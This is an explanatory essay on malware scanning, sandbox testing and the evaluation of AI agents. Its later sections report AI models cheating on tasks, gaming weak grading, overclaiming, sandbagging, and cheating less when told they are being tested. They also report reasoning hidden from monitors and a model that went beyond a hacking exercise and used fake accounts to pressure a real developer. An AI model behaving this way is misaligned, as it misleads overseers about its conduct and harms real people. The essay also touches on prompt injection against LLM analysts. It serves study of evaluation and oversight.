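Most malware authors never needed a tool like this, because they could download or buy a packer. Packers, which were originally meant to make programs smaller, add a routine that restores the real code in memory at launch. A packed file poses much the same problem for a scanner as Cascade did, but the person who packs it doesn't have to know how any of it works. Bueno and colleagues describe the resulting imbalance, in which people have to write signatures by hand while packers produce packed versions automatically.

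Defenders responded with generic unpacking, which lets any packed program unpack itself and then captures the result. The *Eureka* system (Sharif, Yegneswaran and colleagues, 2008) runs the malware and monitors it from inside the operating system. It uses statistics about the bytes in memory to estimate when the real code has appeared, then copies that code out for static analysis. Nearly all antivirus products do some unpacking of this kind before they apply their signatures, according to *SoK* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, 2015).

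A generic unpacker has to recognise the right moment to make its copy. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues measured how difficult packers make this. They ran packed programs in an emulator, recorded every piece of code that a program first wrote into memory and then executed, and sorted the packers into six types. They tested 685 samples made with off-the-shelf packers and 7,729 malware files from 2007 to 2014 that looked encrypted but matched no known packer. Of the latter, 6,088 unpacked themselves during the test, presumably with custom routines.

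| Type | How the program unpacks | Off-the-shelf | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One routine restores everything, then the program starts | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| II | Several routines run one after another | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| III | Several routines run, with jumps back to earlier ones | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| IV | Parts of the packer keep running alongside the program | 12.6% | 13.8% |
| V | The program appears piece by piece | 0.9% | 0.8% |
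| VI | Only one piece is readable at any time | 1.8% | 0.2% |

With packers of types I to IV, the whole original program is readable in memory at some moment. These types account for about 99% of the custom-packed malware, so nearly all of it could in principle be captured complete. But that moment is harder to find than the designers of many unpackers assumed. For instance, some tools look for the original program in the last layer to be unpacked, and in 14% of the custom-packed files it was elsewhere. One commercial packer, ACProtect, produced 216 layers, with the original program in the second.

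The study also found no escalation in packer complexity over the years. Type III made up 63.8% of the custom-packed samples in 2007 and 61.3% in 2014. Stronger packers were on sale, but attackers mostly didn't use them. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues warn that an average packer may already have been enough to defeat automated scanners.

We can't tell from their sample whether that is the explanation. It includes only files that at least three antivirus products had recognised as malicious, so it omits malware that almost every product missed. It also omits packers that translate a program into instructions for an invented processor and never restore the original. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues called these a separate, unsolved problem.

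### Why packing alone proves nothing

If most malware is packed, a scanner could simply block every packed file. The share does seem to be high, though some of the figures are weaker than they look. *WaveAtlas* (2016) cites a thesis by Daniel Reynaud, who found packing in more than 95% of 100,000 malware samples. However, 56% of those samples belonged to a single family, because Reynaud had collected them with a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to be attacked.

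*When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) used a broader sample from a security vendor, covering files from customers around the world over about three years. About 75% of the malicious files were packed, but so were as many as 50% of the harmless ones. Legitimate companies pack their software to protect their intellectual property and to make it harder to use without a licence.

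The formula for the share of alarms that are real shows how little a scanner learns from packing alone. Suppose one file in a thousand is malicious, and use these two percentages as the detection rate and the false positive rate of a scanner that flags every packed file:

(0.75 × 0.001) / (0.75 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0015.

If a file is packed, the chance that it is malicious rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000. This assumes that 50% of harmless files are packed, the highest share that Aghakhani and colleagues saw, so packing would usually be slightly stronger evidence than this. But they also cite a study of three million web downloads in which 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless ones used known packers, which would make packing almost no evidence. More than half of the 69 packers in that study occurred in both groups.

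Many scanners treated packing itself as a sign of malware. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with the commercial packer Themida and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of antivirus engines on each file. More than ten engines flagged 564 of them, although these were Microsoft's own programs and packing had not changed what they did. G DATA cautions that the engines on VirusTotal have only a fraction of the full products' abilities, so the full products might have raised fewer alarms. Even so, a software company that packs its product for ordinary commercial reasons risks having it blocked.

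### Half a million new files a day

Disguise also multiplies the number of files that defenders have to deal with. AV-TEST's *Malware* page says the German testing institute registers over 450,000 new malicious or potentially unwanted programs every day. AV-TEST doesn't seem to have updated this figure recently, because its website had the same sentence in April 2022. In a 2026 press release, AV-TEST reports that its collection of Windows malware grew from 920 million to 995 million samples between 2024 and 2025, which is about 205,000 a day if that growth took one year. The antivirus company Kaspersky detected half a million malicious files a day in 2025, according to its *The number of the year*.

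These counts depend on what each organisation includes, and they are not rising very fast. AV-TEST's daily figure was already 390,000 in 2014, according to Security Affairs' *AV-Test statistics 2014*. *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026), from Germany's federal IT security office (BSI), reports 20% fewer new malware variants arriving by email than in the previous reporting period. That drop is only limited reassurance, because attackers are increasingly exploiting weaknesses in systems reachable from the internet, which doesn't require anyone to open an attachment.

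Aghakhani and colleagues note that some of the samples VirusTotal receives are repacked versions of earlier ones, with identical behaviour. Repacking changes a file's hash, so a hash list that includes the original will still miss the repacked version, just as it would miss a newly written virus.

People can't examine this many files by hand. Bueno and colleagues estimate that manual analysis takes a couple of hours per sample. At two hours each, a day's 450,000 files would take 900,000 hours, or more than 110,000 analysts working eight-hour days. A byte pattern or family rule that covers thousands of copies saves most of this labour. G DATA says vendors now also use machine learning, both to write signatures automatically and to recognise malware directly.

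### Signatures for the parts of an agent

An AI agent comes with many files that a scanner can check in the same way. If somebody uploads one malicious skill to a marketplace under fifty names, a single pattern can catch all fifty copies with almost no effort. A hash can identify an exact copy of a model known to contain a backdoor, but even a little further training would change the hash.

But the instructions in a skill are much easier to vary than machine code. Simile's author needed thousands of lines of code to rewrite a virus without breaking it. There are hundreds of ordinary ways to ask an assistant to forward the last ten emails, and a language model will understand nearly all of them. A pattern written for one wording won't match the others. A rule loose enough to cover them all would also flag many harmless email skills.

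Somebody also has to find and analyse a bad example before a signature can be written for it. If the office manager's new skill matches nothing on the list, the firm has learned only that nobody has reported this skill or a close copy of it. If the skill went online yesterday, that is very little evidence that it is safe.

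## Did machine learning make scanning before execution reliable?

Machine learning made scanners much better at recognising malware that no analyst has examined, but they still make more mistakes in real use than in laboratory tests. A learned classifier estimates whether a new file looks more like the malicious or the harmless files in its training data, instead of looking for a known pattern.

### From a file to a verdict

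Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, published a dataset for training and testing such classifiers. It describes 3.2 million files that people first uploaded to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024, with malicious and harmless files in almost equal numbers. Most are Windows programs, but there are also Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs. The classifier that comes with the dataset works as follows:

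1. Software converts each file into 2,568 numbers, called features, without running it. They include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, details of its digital signature, and whether it contains any of 76 text patterns, such as web addresses.
2. Each training file gets a label. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and harmless if none did in a scan at least 30 days after the first upload. They discarded the files in between.
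3. A learning algorithm builds 500 small decision trees, one after another. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and each new tree corrects some of the errors that the earlier ones left.
4. For a new file, the trees' outputs add up to a score. The scanner flags the file if the score is above a threshold.

Lowering the threshold for flagging a file catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. Joyce and colleagues trained the classifier on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless test files, it detected 94.48% of the malicious ones. It therefore caught about 286,000 malicious files, missed about 17,000 and raised about 3,000 false alarms.

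This is a strong result, because every test file was new to VirusTotal after the training period. A list of the training files' hashes would have matched none of them. But a false positive rate of 1% is a thousand times what G DATA considers tolerable, and Joyce and colleagues say that many uses need a rate below 0.1%. The test was also a little easier than real life, because the researchers left out files on which antivirus products disagreed. They looked up the labels at least 90 days after each file appeared, so no vendor could have had exactly this classifier when the first test files arrived.

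### Files that every antivirus product missed

The dataset also includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged at first. Joyce and colleagues report a precision-recall score, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over all possible detection rates, with 1 being perfect. Their classifier scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set but only 0.572 on the challenge files mixed with the harmless files from the ordinary test set.

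The score falls when malware is rare, and malware made up only 2% of this test set, compared with half of the ordinary one. That explains part of the drop, but it can't explain all of it. Joyce and colleagues also tested the classifier on 2,709 files from malware families that were absent from the training data. Malware was even rarer in that test set, yet the classifier scored 0.899. So an unfamiliar family is harder to detect than a new version of a familiar one, and the challenge files are harder still. Many of the products that missed them already used machine learning, so the challenge set consists largely of files that are hard to detect with similar methods.

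### Training on the future

Research papers had reported even better results for Android malware. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, cite F1 scores as high as 0.99 and argue that flawed tests had inflated them. The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

Researchers often shuffle files from several years, train a classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. A classifier tested on malware from 2015 may then have trained on later versions of the same malware. No scanner in use has that advantage. TESSERACT corrects for this with three rules:

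- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The malicious and harmless files in each test period must come from the same months. Otherwise the classifier may just learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test must match what users encounter, which the researchers put at about 10% for Android apps.

In an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) applied these rules to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They rebuilt two well-known classifiers, Drebin and a neural network called DeepDrebin, which use features such as the permissions an app requests. With shuffled files, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When the researchers trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next four years, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36, so the neural network held up no better than the simpler method. Drebin averaged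 0.75 in the first three months of testing, but only 0.14 in the last three.

Retraining recovers much of the loss. When Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the new apps, its four-year average rose from 0.50 to 0.79, but this required labels for 201,490 apps. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, the labelling would take nearly seven years. Labelling only the 1% of apps with the least certain classifications took 1,993 labels and raised the average to 0.63.

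The Android figures are probably worse than typical. Windows malware changed more slowly in the same study, and a classifier trained on three months of Windows files averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months. EMBER2024 also tested its classifier on newer files than it was trained on, and the classifier still did well up to 12 weeks later. A product that receives frequent updates should therefore decline much less than Drebin did over four years without updates.

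### Learning the packer instead of the program

A classifier can also learn the wrong thing when its training files are the right age. Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether classifiers recognise malicious programs or just the packing around them. They collected 50,724 Windows programs and used a sandbox and antivirus reports to establish which were malicious. They packed these programs with nine common packers and one of their own, producing 341,444 packed copies. They knew whether each copy was malicious and which packer had produced it, so they could vary one without the other.

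Researchers first trained a classifier on unpacked harmless programs and packed malicious ones. It wrongly flagged 2.64% of unpacked harmless programs but 23.40% of packed harmless ones. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on harmless programs packed with one group of packers and malicious programs packed with the rest, then swapped the groups for the test. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, far worse than chance, because the classifier had learned which packers went with which label.

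The classifier did better when each packer appeared equally often among the harmless and malicious programs in its training data. It then wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless programs and missed about 11% of malicious ones, even though it had trained on no unpacked programs. Most packers evidently leave some useful traces of the original file, but these traces may have nothing to do with what the program does, and they vary between packers.

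The researchers therefore left one packer at a time out of the training data. For six of the nine packers, the false positive rate on the omitted packer stayed between about 5% and 17%. For the other three, it was 44%, 47% and 83%. A classifier trained only on the laboratory copies also missed about 42% of the packed malware collected from real users, much of which probably used custom packers. On programs packed with the researchers' own packer, which hides everything about the original program until it runs, accuracy dropped to 50%, the same as guessing, once they removed clues such as file size.

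Commercial products had the same weakness. Of the 613 Windows programs packed with Themida, 553 were flagged by at least five of the six VirusTotal engines that relied on machine learning to judge files without running them. Such mistakes can spread because researchers often take training labels from antivirus products. EMBER2024 also does this, but it removes some of the doubtful cases by requiring harmless files to have no detections and malicious files to have at least five.

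### Attackers who test their malware against the scanner

All these error rates come from files that nobody wrote to defeat the classifier being tested. When Aghakhani and colleagues altered malicious files that their classifier had detected, without changing what the files did, the classifier no longer flagged them. They report that another group got a commercial machine-learning product from Cylance to let the well-known ransomware WannaCry through.

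Detection rates fall when attackers adapt, and the size of the drop depends on their effort and on how freely they can query the scanner. An attacker who can keep trying variants may therefore have more than a 6% chance of getting past a scanner that detected 94% of last year's malware.

### One million files

Even without an adapting attacker, false alarms pile up because malware is rare. Suppose a scanner checks one million files, of which 1,000 are malicious, with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 990 malicious files and 9,990 harmless ones, so the share of its alarms that are real is

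990 / (990 + 9,990) ≈ 9%.

A perfect detection rate would barely help, since it would add only ten real alarms. Reducing the false positive rate makes a much larger difference:

| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 990 | about 100 | 91% |
| 0.001% | 990 | about 10 | 99% |

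The table keeps the detection rate at 99% to isolate the effect, although in practice a higher threshold would lower it.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* considers a small computer network with two intrusions a day. It calculates that even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Studies of industrial control rooms suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Even the 0.1% row in the table doesn't meet that standard.

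The scanner's results are more reliable for the files it passes. In the example, it clears 989,010 harmless files and 10 malicious ones, so the chance that a cleared file is malicious falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 99,000. This is very useful to someone deciding whether to open an ordinary attachment, but much less useful for judging a file that somebody prepared specifically for that person.

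Vendors have good reason to use these classifiers despite the errors. Joyce and colleagues say that the antivirus products on VirusTotal combine signatures, which cover known threats, with heuristics and machine learning, which cover new or altered malware. A classifier can also send a doubtful file for slower analysis instead of blocking it, so a false alarm does less harm.

### Language models as malware analysts

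The slower analysis traditionally needs a human expert, who takes the program apart to find out what it does. Since 2025, several groups have given this job to language models. One of the first large tests involved Project Ire, an AI agent that Microsoft launched in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* explains that the agent uses decompilers, which turn machine code back into more readable code, and examines the program function by function. The agent then writes a report with the evidence for its verdict.

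On a public collection of Windows drivers, the agent found 83% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Microsoft then tried it on nearly 4,000 files that none of the company's other automated tools could classify. The agent found only 26% of the malware in that set and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files, but 89% of the files it flagged were malicious.

The three figures are consistent only if slightly more than half of the tested files were malicious, which would explain why so many alarms were right even though 4% of harmless files caused one. Among the million files in the earlier example, the same rates would produce 260 real alarms and almost 40,000 false ones. Project Ire is more useful as a second stage for the hard cases, where finding a quarter of the malware automatically still saves experts a lot of work. Microsoft planned to use it this way inside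 its Defender organisation.

Newer models have not removed the tradeoff between missed malware and false alarms. *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 600 Windows programs, half of them malicious. A model could call a program benign or malicious, or pass it on as suspicious for deeper analysis. The programs averaged about 1,000 functions, so the models read only a selection, typically around 40. The best performer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65% of the malware, passed on another 12%, and cleared the remaining 23% as benign. It cleared 94% of the harmless programs. Gemma 4 26B flagged 88% of the malware but also raised suspicion about most of the harmless programs.

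These models had trouble with packing too. Packed programs, installers and similar wrappers made up 31% of the test set but 44% of the malware that the models missed. Large programs were also harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78% of the malware in the smallest fifth of files but only 33% in the largest fifth. Sava and colleagues point out that most files in real use are harmless, so malware would make up a smaller share of the files a model passes on than it did in their test.

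A language model can explain its verdict in readable terms, unlike a sum of 500 decision trees, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached the verdict. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) tried to avoid this problem by having models list specific claims about a program, such as signs that it would restart itself after a reboot. A fixed formula then turned the claims into a verdict that anyone could recalculate. Across six models and 1,195 programs, this method was 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points less accurate than asking the model for a verdict directly. An inspector who wants a fully traceable decision therefore has to accept more errors, at least with this formula.

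Models also report malicious behaviour that isn't there. In tests described in *Malaika* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 identified more of the malware's actual behaviours than any other system. But Malaika, a system built specifically for malware analysis, made 68.9% fewer false attributions than Claude Code.

Finally, unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection from the file it is judging. Choi therefore marked all text from the programs as untrusted and told the models not to follow any instructions in it. This precaution is harder to maintain when a model inspects an agent's skill, because the model has to understand the skill's instructions to judge whether they are harmful.

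## Does a trial run in a test environment show what a program or an AI agent will do later?

A trial run shows what a program did on one machine, usually for a few minutes. That is enough to recognise most malware, but it is weak evidence that an unfamiliar program is harmless, and weaker still if the program can tell it is being watched. Trial runs of AI agents have the same weakness, and the newest models often suspect that they are being tested. Few experiments have measured how much this suspicion changes their behaviour, so its effect is less clear.

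### What a malware sandbox records

Defenders turned to trial runs because even a well-disguised program has to act to do damage. A malware sandbox automatically runs the suspect file for a fixed time on an isolated computer, often a simulated one.

The sandbox mainly records system calls, a program's requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or contact a server. Analysts group these into broader actions, such as creating a file, changing a Windows setting or starting another program. If a supposed invoice viewer copies itself into a system folder and then contacts an unknown server, the record shows this however well the code was disguised. Analysts use such records to write detection rules, sort malware into families and train classifiers.

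The record of a trial run still needs interpreting. Aonzo and colleagues point out that a program may upload files to a cloud folder to steal them or to back them up, and that a scheduled task may restart malware after a reboot or run ordinary automation.

### How long does a run need to be?

For years nobody had good evidence on how long a trial run should last. The designers of an early sandbox reported in 2007 that two minutes gave the most accurate results, but they described no experiment. *Does Every Second Count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) found that later researchers had used run times from 30 seconds to an hour, mostly without explaining why.

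Security companies don't publish their settings either, so Küchler and colleagues wrote a harmless program that reported back to them every ten seconds and submitted it to VirusTotal and other online services. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it. Twenty-three of them ran it only once, for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and none of the others ran it for more than 4 minutes at a time.

The reason is probably workload. AV-TEST registers 450,000 new files every day. Running each one for two minutes would keep 625 sandboxes busy around the clock, and running each for ten minutes would take 3,125.

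To find out what the short runs miss, Küchler and colleagues ran 100,000 programs for up to 15 minutes each and recorded all the code they executed. Most programs either finished within two minutes or were still running after ten. But 98% of the code that ran at all ran in the first two minutes. After that, the programs mostly repeated themselves, as ransomware does when it encrypts one file after another.

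The researchers also trained a classifier to separate malicious from harmless programs using their system calls. They measured it by the chance that a randomly chosen malicious program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This was 0.968 with only the first minute of data and 0.966 with the first ten, so the extra nine minutes didn't help. They recommend two minutes for classification, with an allowance for the slowdown that the sandbox causes.

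Higher Education Press' *Optimizing sandbox execution time to improve cyber threat intelligence collection* (2026) reports a similar result from 111,747 malware samples. Over 90% of the useful information appeared in the first three minutes, and the researchers recommend running samples for three to five minutes. A longer run is still worthwhile for some purposes, such as finding the servers that malware contacts. An older study that Küchler and colleagues cite ran malware for up to an hour, and the first five minutes revealed only 23.6% of those servers.

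The 98% is a share of the code that ran during the test, not of all the code in the program. A single run typically executed only 10% to 40% of a program's code. Some of the rest may be unused library functions, but some may run only on a certain date, after a command from a server, or when a particular kind of document is present. Running the program for another hour won't trigger code that needs a document the test environment lacks. About a fifth of the malicious programs that ran for the full 15 minutes had a graphical interface and may have been waiting for a user to click.

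### The same malware on other machines

A sandbox is also only one computer, and malware's behavior varies a great deal from one computer to the next. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, measured this using records from an antivirus product installed on 5.4 million real computers. The records cover 7.6 million runs in 2018, all started by users during normal use. Nobody knew at the time which programs were malicious, so the researchers looked up the verdicts a year later. They kept only programs that had run on at least ten machines.

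For each program, they compared runs on different machines in the same week. They sorted the runs from fewest actions to most, then subtracted the number of actions in the run one quarter of the way up the list from the number in the run three quarters of the way up. This excludes extreme results, such as a run that stopped early because somebody switched the computer off. The table shows the difference for the median program of each kind. "Unwanted" programs, such as adware, fall short of outright malware.

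| | Malware | Unwanted | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs studied | 2,424 | 1,621 | 22,443 |
| Difference in all actions | 59 | 19 | 8 |
| Difference in files created | 34 | 3 | 2 |
| Difference in registry changes | 7.5 | 3 | 1 |

An average run contained about 150 actions, so a difference of 59 is large. Runs can differ for reasons other than evasion. One sample of the Ramnit worm carried out a long series of extra actions in an attempt to gain administrator rights, but only on a certain version of Windows and only when the user lacked those rights. A detection rule based on those actions would have missed Ramnit on most other machines.

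Malware also changed over time. One remote administration tool at first installed five library files and one program. On April 3, 2018, it began to install seven more libraries and three new programs. A sandbox test in March could not have recorded these additional files.

A few more runs help a lot. Avllazagaj and colleagues found that the file names seen on three machines covered 90% of a sample's runs on average, and that going beyond four machines added little. But the machines have to really differ, and most of the sandboxes that ran Küchler's test program ran it only once. Avllazagaj's study also covers only malware that had already got past the antivirus product's static checks, so ordinary malware may vary less.

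### Malware that stays quiet

Some malware checks whether it is running in a sandbox and, if it detects one, hides its harmful behaviour. It may crash, stall or act like an ordinary program. Aonzo and colleagues describe a decades-long competition in which defenders make sandboxes more realistic and malware authors look for the remaining differences from real machines. Security researchers call such a check a "red pill" and a measure that hides the sandbox a "blue pill", after the film *The Matrix*.

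This limits what the studies of run length can show. Küchler and colleagues removed samples that clearly failed to run properly, but say they can't rule out that others recognised the sandbox and kept running without doing anything malicious. Such a program would still count towards the 98%. The records from real computers are better in this respect, because the programs were not in a sandbox.

Defenders can run the same file in several environments and compare the results. A difference in behavior is suspicious, though the table above shows that it may have an innocent cause. Researchers have also built tools that force a program to run code it would otherwise skip, but Küchler and colleagues consider them far too slow for services that process files in bulk.

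### Why tests of AI agents may have the same weakness

Suppose the firm with the office assistant runs it on 100 invented emails and it leaks nothing. An assistant that leaked something on 3% of emails would still pass this test about one time in twenty, since 0.97^100 ≈ 0.05. At 50 emails a day, it would leak something three times every two days on average. The firm would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a leak rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. These figures assume that the invented emails resemble the real ones and that the assistant treats both the same way.

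Aonzo and colleagues question the last assumption. They argue that whenever a system can observe the conditions of its test and adapt to them, the test becomes part of the system's input. Its behaviour may then depend on the test, just as it depends on the task. They expect this to become a plausible problem for an agent under three conditions:

1. The agent works over several steps.
2. It can examine its surroundings through its tools and interpret what it finds.
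3. Something in its training, selection or deployment makes it useful for the agent to appear safe.

The office assistant meets the first two conditions once it can search a mailbox. The third depends on how its developer trained and selected the model. A developer that rejects models with bad test results unintentionally creates such a pressure, because a model that behaves well only in tests would pass them.

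Malware tries to detect a test by looking for technical traces of a simulated computer, but an agent can also consider whether its task makes sense. A mailbox in which every message arrived yesterday and nobody ever makes a joke might seem odd to a language model, even if the surrounding software is identical to the real thing.

*Evasive Intelligence* is an argument, not an experiment, and its authors call the existing evidence preliminary. They mention studies in which models deliberately did badly on particular capability tests while doing well elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging, but these were controlled set-ups. Aonzo and colleagues draw five recommendations from malware analysis:

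- **Plan for the possibility.** Testers should list what the agent can observe and what it might gain by behaving differently in a test.
- **Vary the test.** They should run the same tasks with different tools, logging and response times, and report the worst result.
- **Use shadow executions.** The agent works with realistic services, but the test system holds back anything irreversible. The firm could, for instance, let the assistant "send" mail that never leaves the building.
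- **Watch for probing.** An agent that repeatedly checks its surroundings is giving a warning sign, and testers should limit what it can find out.
- **Test again after deployment**, at times the agent cannot predict.

Reporting the worst result is the most demanding of these for a buyer. Agents' behavior varies from run to run, so many harmless agents will also look bad in the worst of twenty set-ups. The firm would have to repeat each set-up often enough to tell a real difference between set-ups from chance.

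### What the test gives away

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, makes the same comparison with sandbox evasion and gives it a mathematical form. The paper uses "regime leakage" for any cue that distinguishes testing from real use. It defines a gap between a model's expected harm in the two situations and proves that

gap ≤ B√(2I),

where B is the greatest harm that a single action can do. I is the mutual information between the model's internal state and the situation it is in, or how much somebody could learn about the situation by looking at that state. If the state contains no trace of the difference, I is zero and so is the gap.

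Suppose half of all sessions are tests, a harmful act counts as 1, and a model can tell tests from real use only 55% of the time. If it misbehaves whenever it guesses that a session is real, it misbehaves in 55% of real sessions and 45% of tests, a gap of ten percentage points. Its guess carries about 0.005 nats (the formula's unit) of information, so the formula allows a gap of about √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1, the same as the gap here.

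So a model that is bad at recognising tests can't hide much misbehaviour by guessing when it is being tested. This model would misbehave in nearly half of its tests, and testers would notice. The exception is a cue that appears only in real use. If 10% of real sessions contained such a cue and the model misbehaved in exactly those sessions, it would pass every test and still do harm. When the model can always tell tests from real use, the formula gives a limit of about 1.18, which rules nothing out because the gap can't exceed 1.

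Testers can't get a guarantee just by measuring I. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal numbers whether it is in a test. The information is there if the probe succeeds, but a failed probe doesn't rule it out, because the information may be somewhere else or in a form the probe can't read. Writing more tests doesn't help if they all share the same feature that identifies them as tests.

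Santos-Grueiro also tried to train the information out of two open-weight models that had been given behaviours of this kind, such as writing insecure code only when a certain cue was present. The training suppressed the bad behaviour without measurable loss on the models' tasks, but in some runs the behaviour came back under stronger training, possibly because the model had stored the cue elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro therefore claims only that the method makes such behaviour harder for a model to maintain.

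Santos-Grueiro names two ways the comparison with malware is inexact. First, programmers write malware, while language models acquire their behaviour through training, which favours some solutions over others. Second, malware runs either inside a sandbox or outside one, but the difference between testing a language model and using it for real can be a matter of degree. For example, a firm might try out an assistant on real mail for a week while somebody checks every reply.

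### How often do models suspect a test?

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, is now very common in the strongest models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, discussed it in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote outright in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

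The 96% counts how often Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in a test, not how often it was sure. The figure alone doesn't show whether the model can tell tests from real work, because that also depends on how often it has the same thought during real work. If that rate were also 96%, the thought would carry no information about where the model is, but if it were 1%, the model would be excellent at detecting tests.

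Anthropic's findings are similar to AISI's. Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more prevalent than Anthropic believed. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

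Much of this evidence comes from reading what models write while they reason, and that method is getting less reliable. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also conclude that it is in a test and leave no written sign of it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

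### Does the suspicion change what a model does?

An AI agent can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Anthropic asks for this in the document it uses to shape Claude's character, which says that Claude may point out that it seems to be in a test but should behave consistently whether or not it is being tested.

The cleanest way to separate the two is to run the same task twice and change only what the model is told. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with two versions of Claude Fable, Anthropic's general-release model. The task contained a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. In half the experiment, the prompt began with an extra sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

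| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

When an added sentence told Fable 5.2 that somebody was measuring its behaviour, it cheated about a fifth as often as it did without that sentence. Fable 5.1 hardly changed when told the same thing. A tester who used only the version with the added sentence would have thought Fable 5.2 far more honest than it was without it.

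This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The extra sentence had seemed the most revealing one in earlier work, so other hints may have less effect. It may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave, like a camera sign in a shop, without careful reasoning about tests.

However, other results in the same post suggest that the difference isn't limited to that sentence. On a set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, and was mainly better at avoiding obvious traps.

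Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state review transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavioural tests, and a judge then scored each one. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

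This is much more useful to a screener than the 96%, because it concerns choices and not just thoughts. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request more firmly, or it might take a risk it would avoid with real people. In these two cases, a buyer would adjust the test results in opposite directions.

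### When a model thinks real people are part of the test

The second possibility has already caused harm. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left the internet connection on, as they normally did then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it reportedly used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

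Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. So its belief that everything was simulated can't fully explain what it did, and may have been partly an excuse. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

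An AI model that mistakes real people for characters in an exercise may do things to them that it would only do in an exercise. Malware doesn't pose this risk, because a malicious program that mistakes a real computer for a sandbox holds back its harmful behavior and the user is spared.

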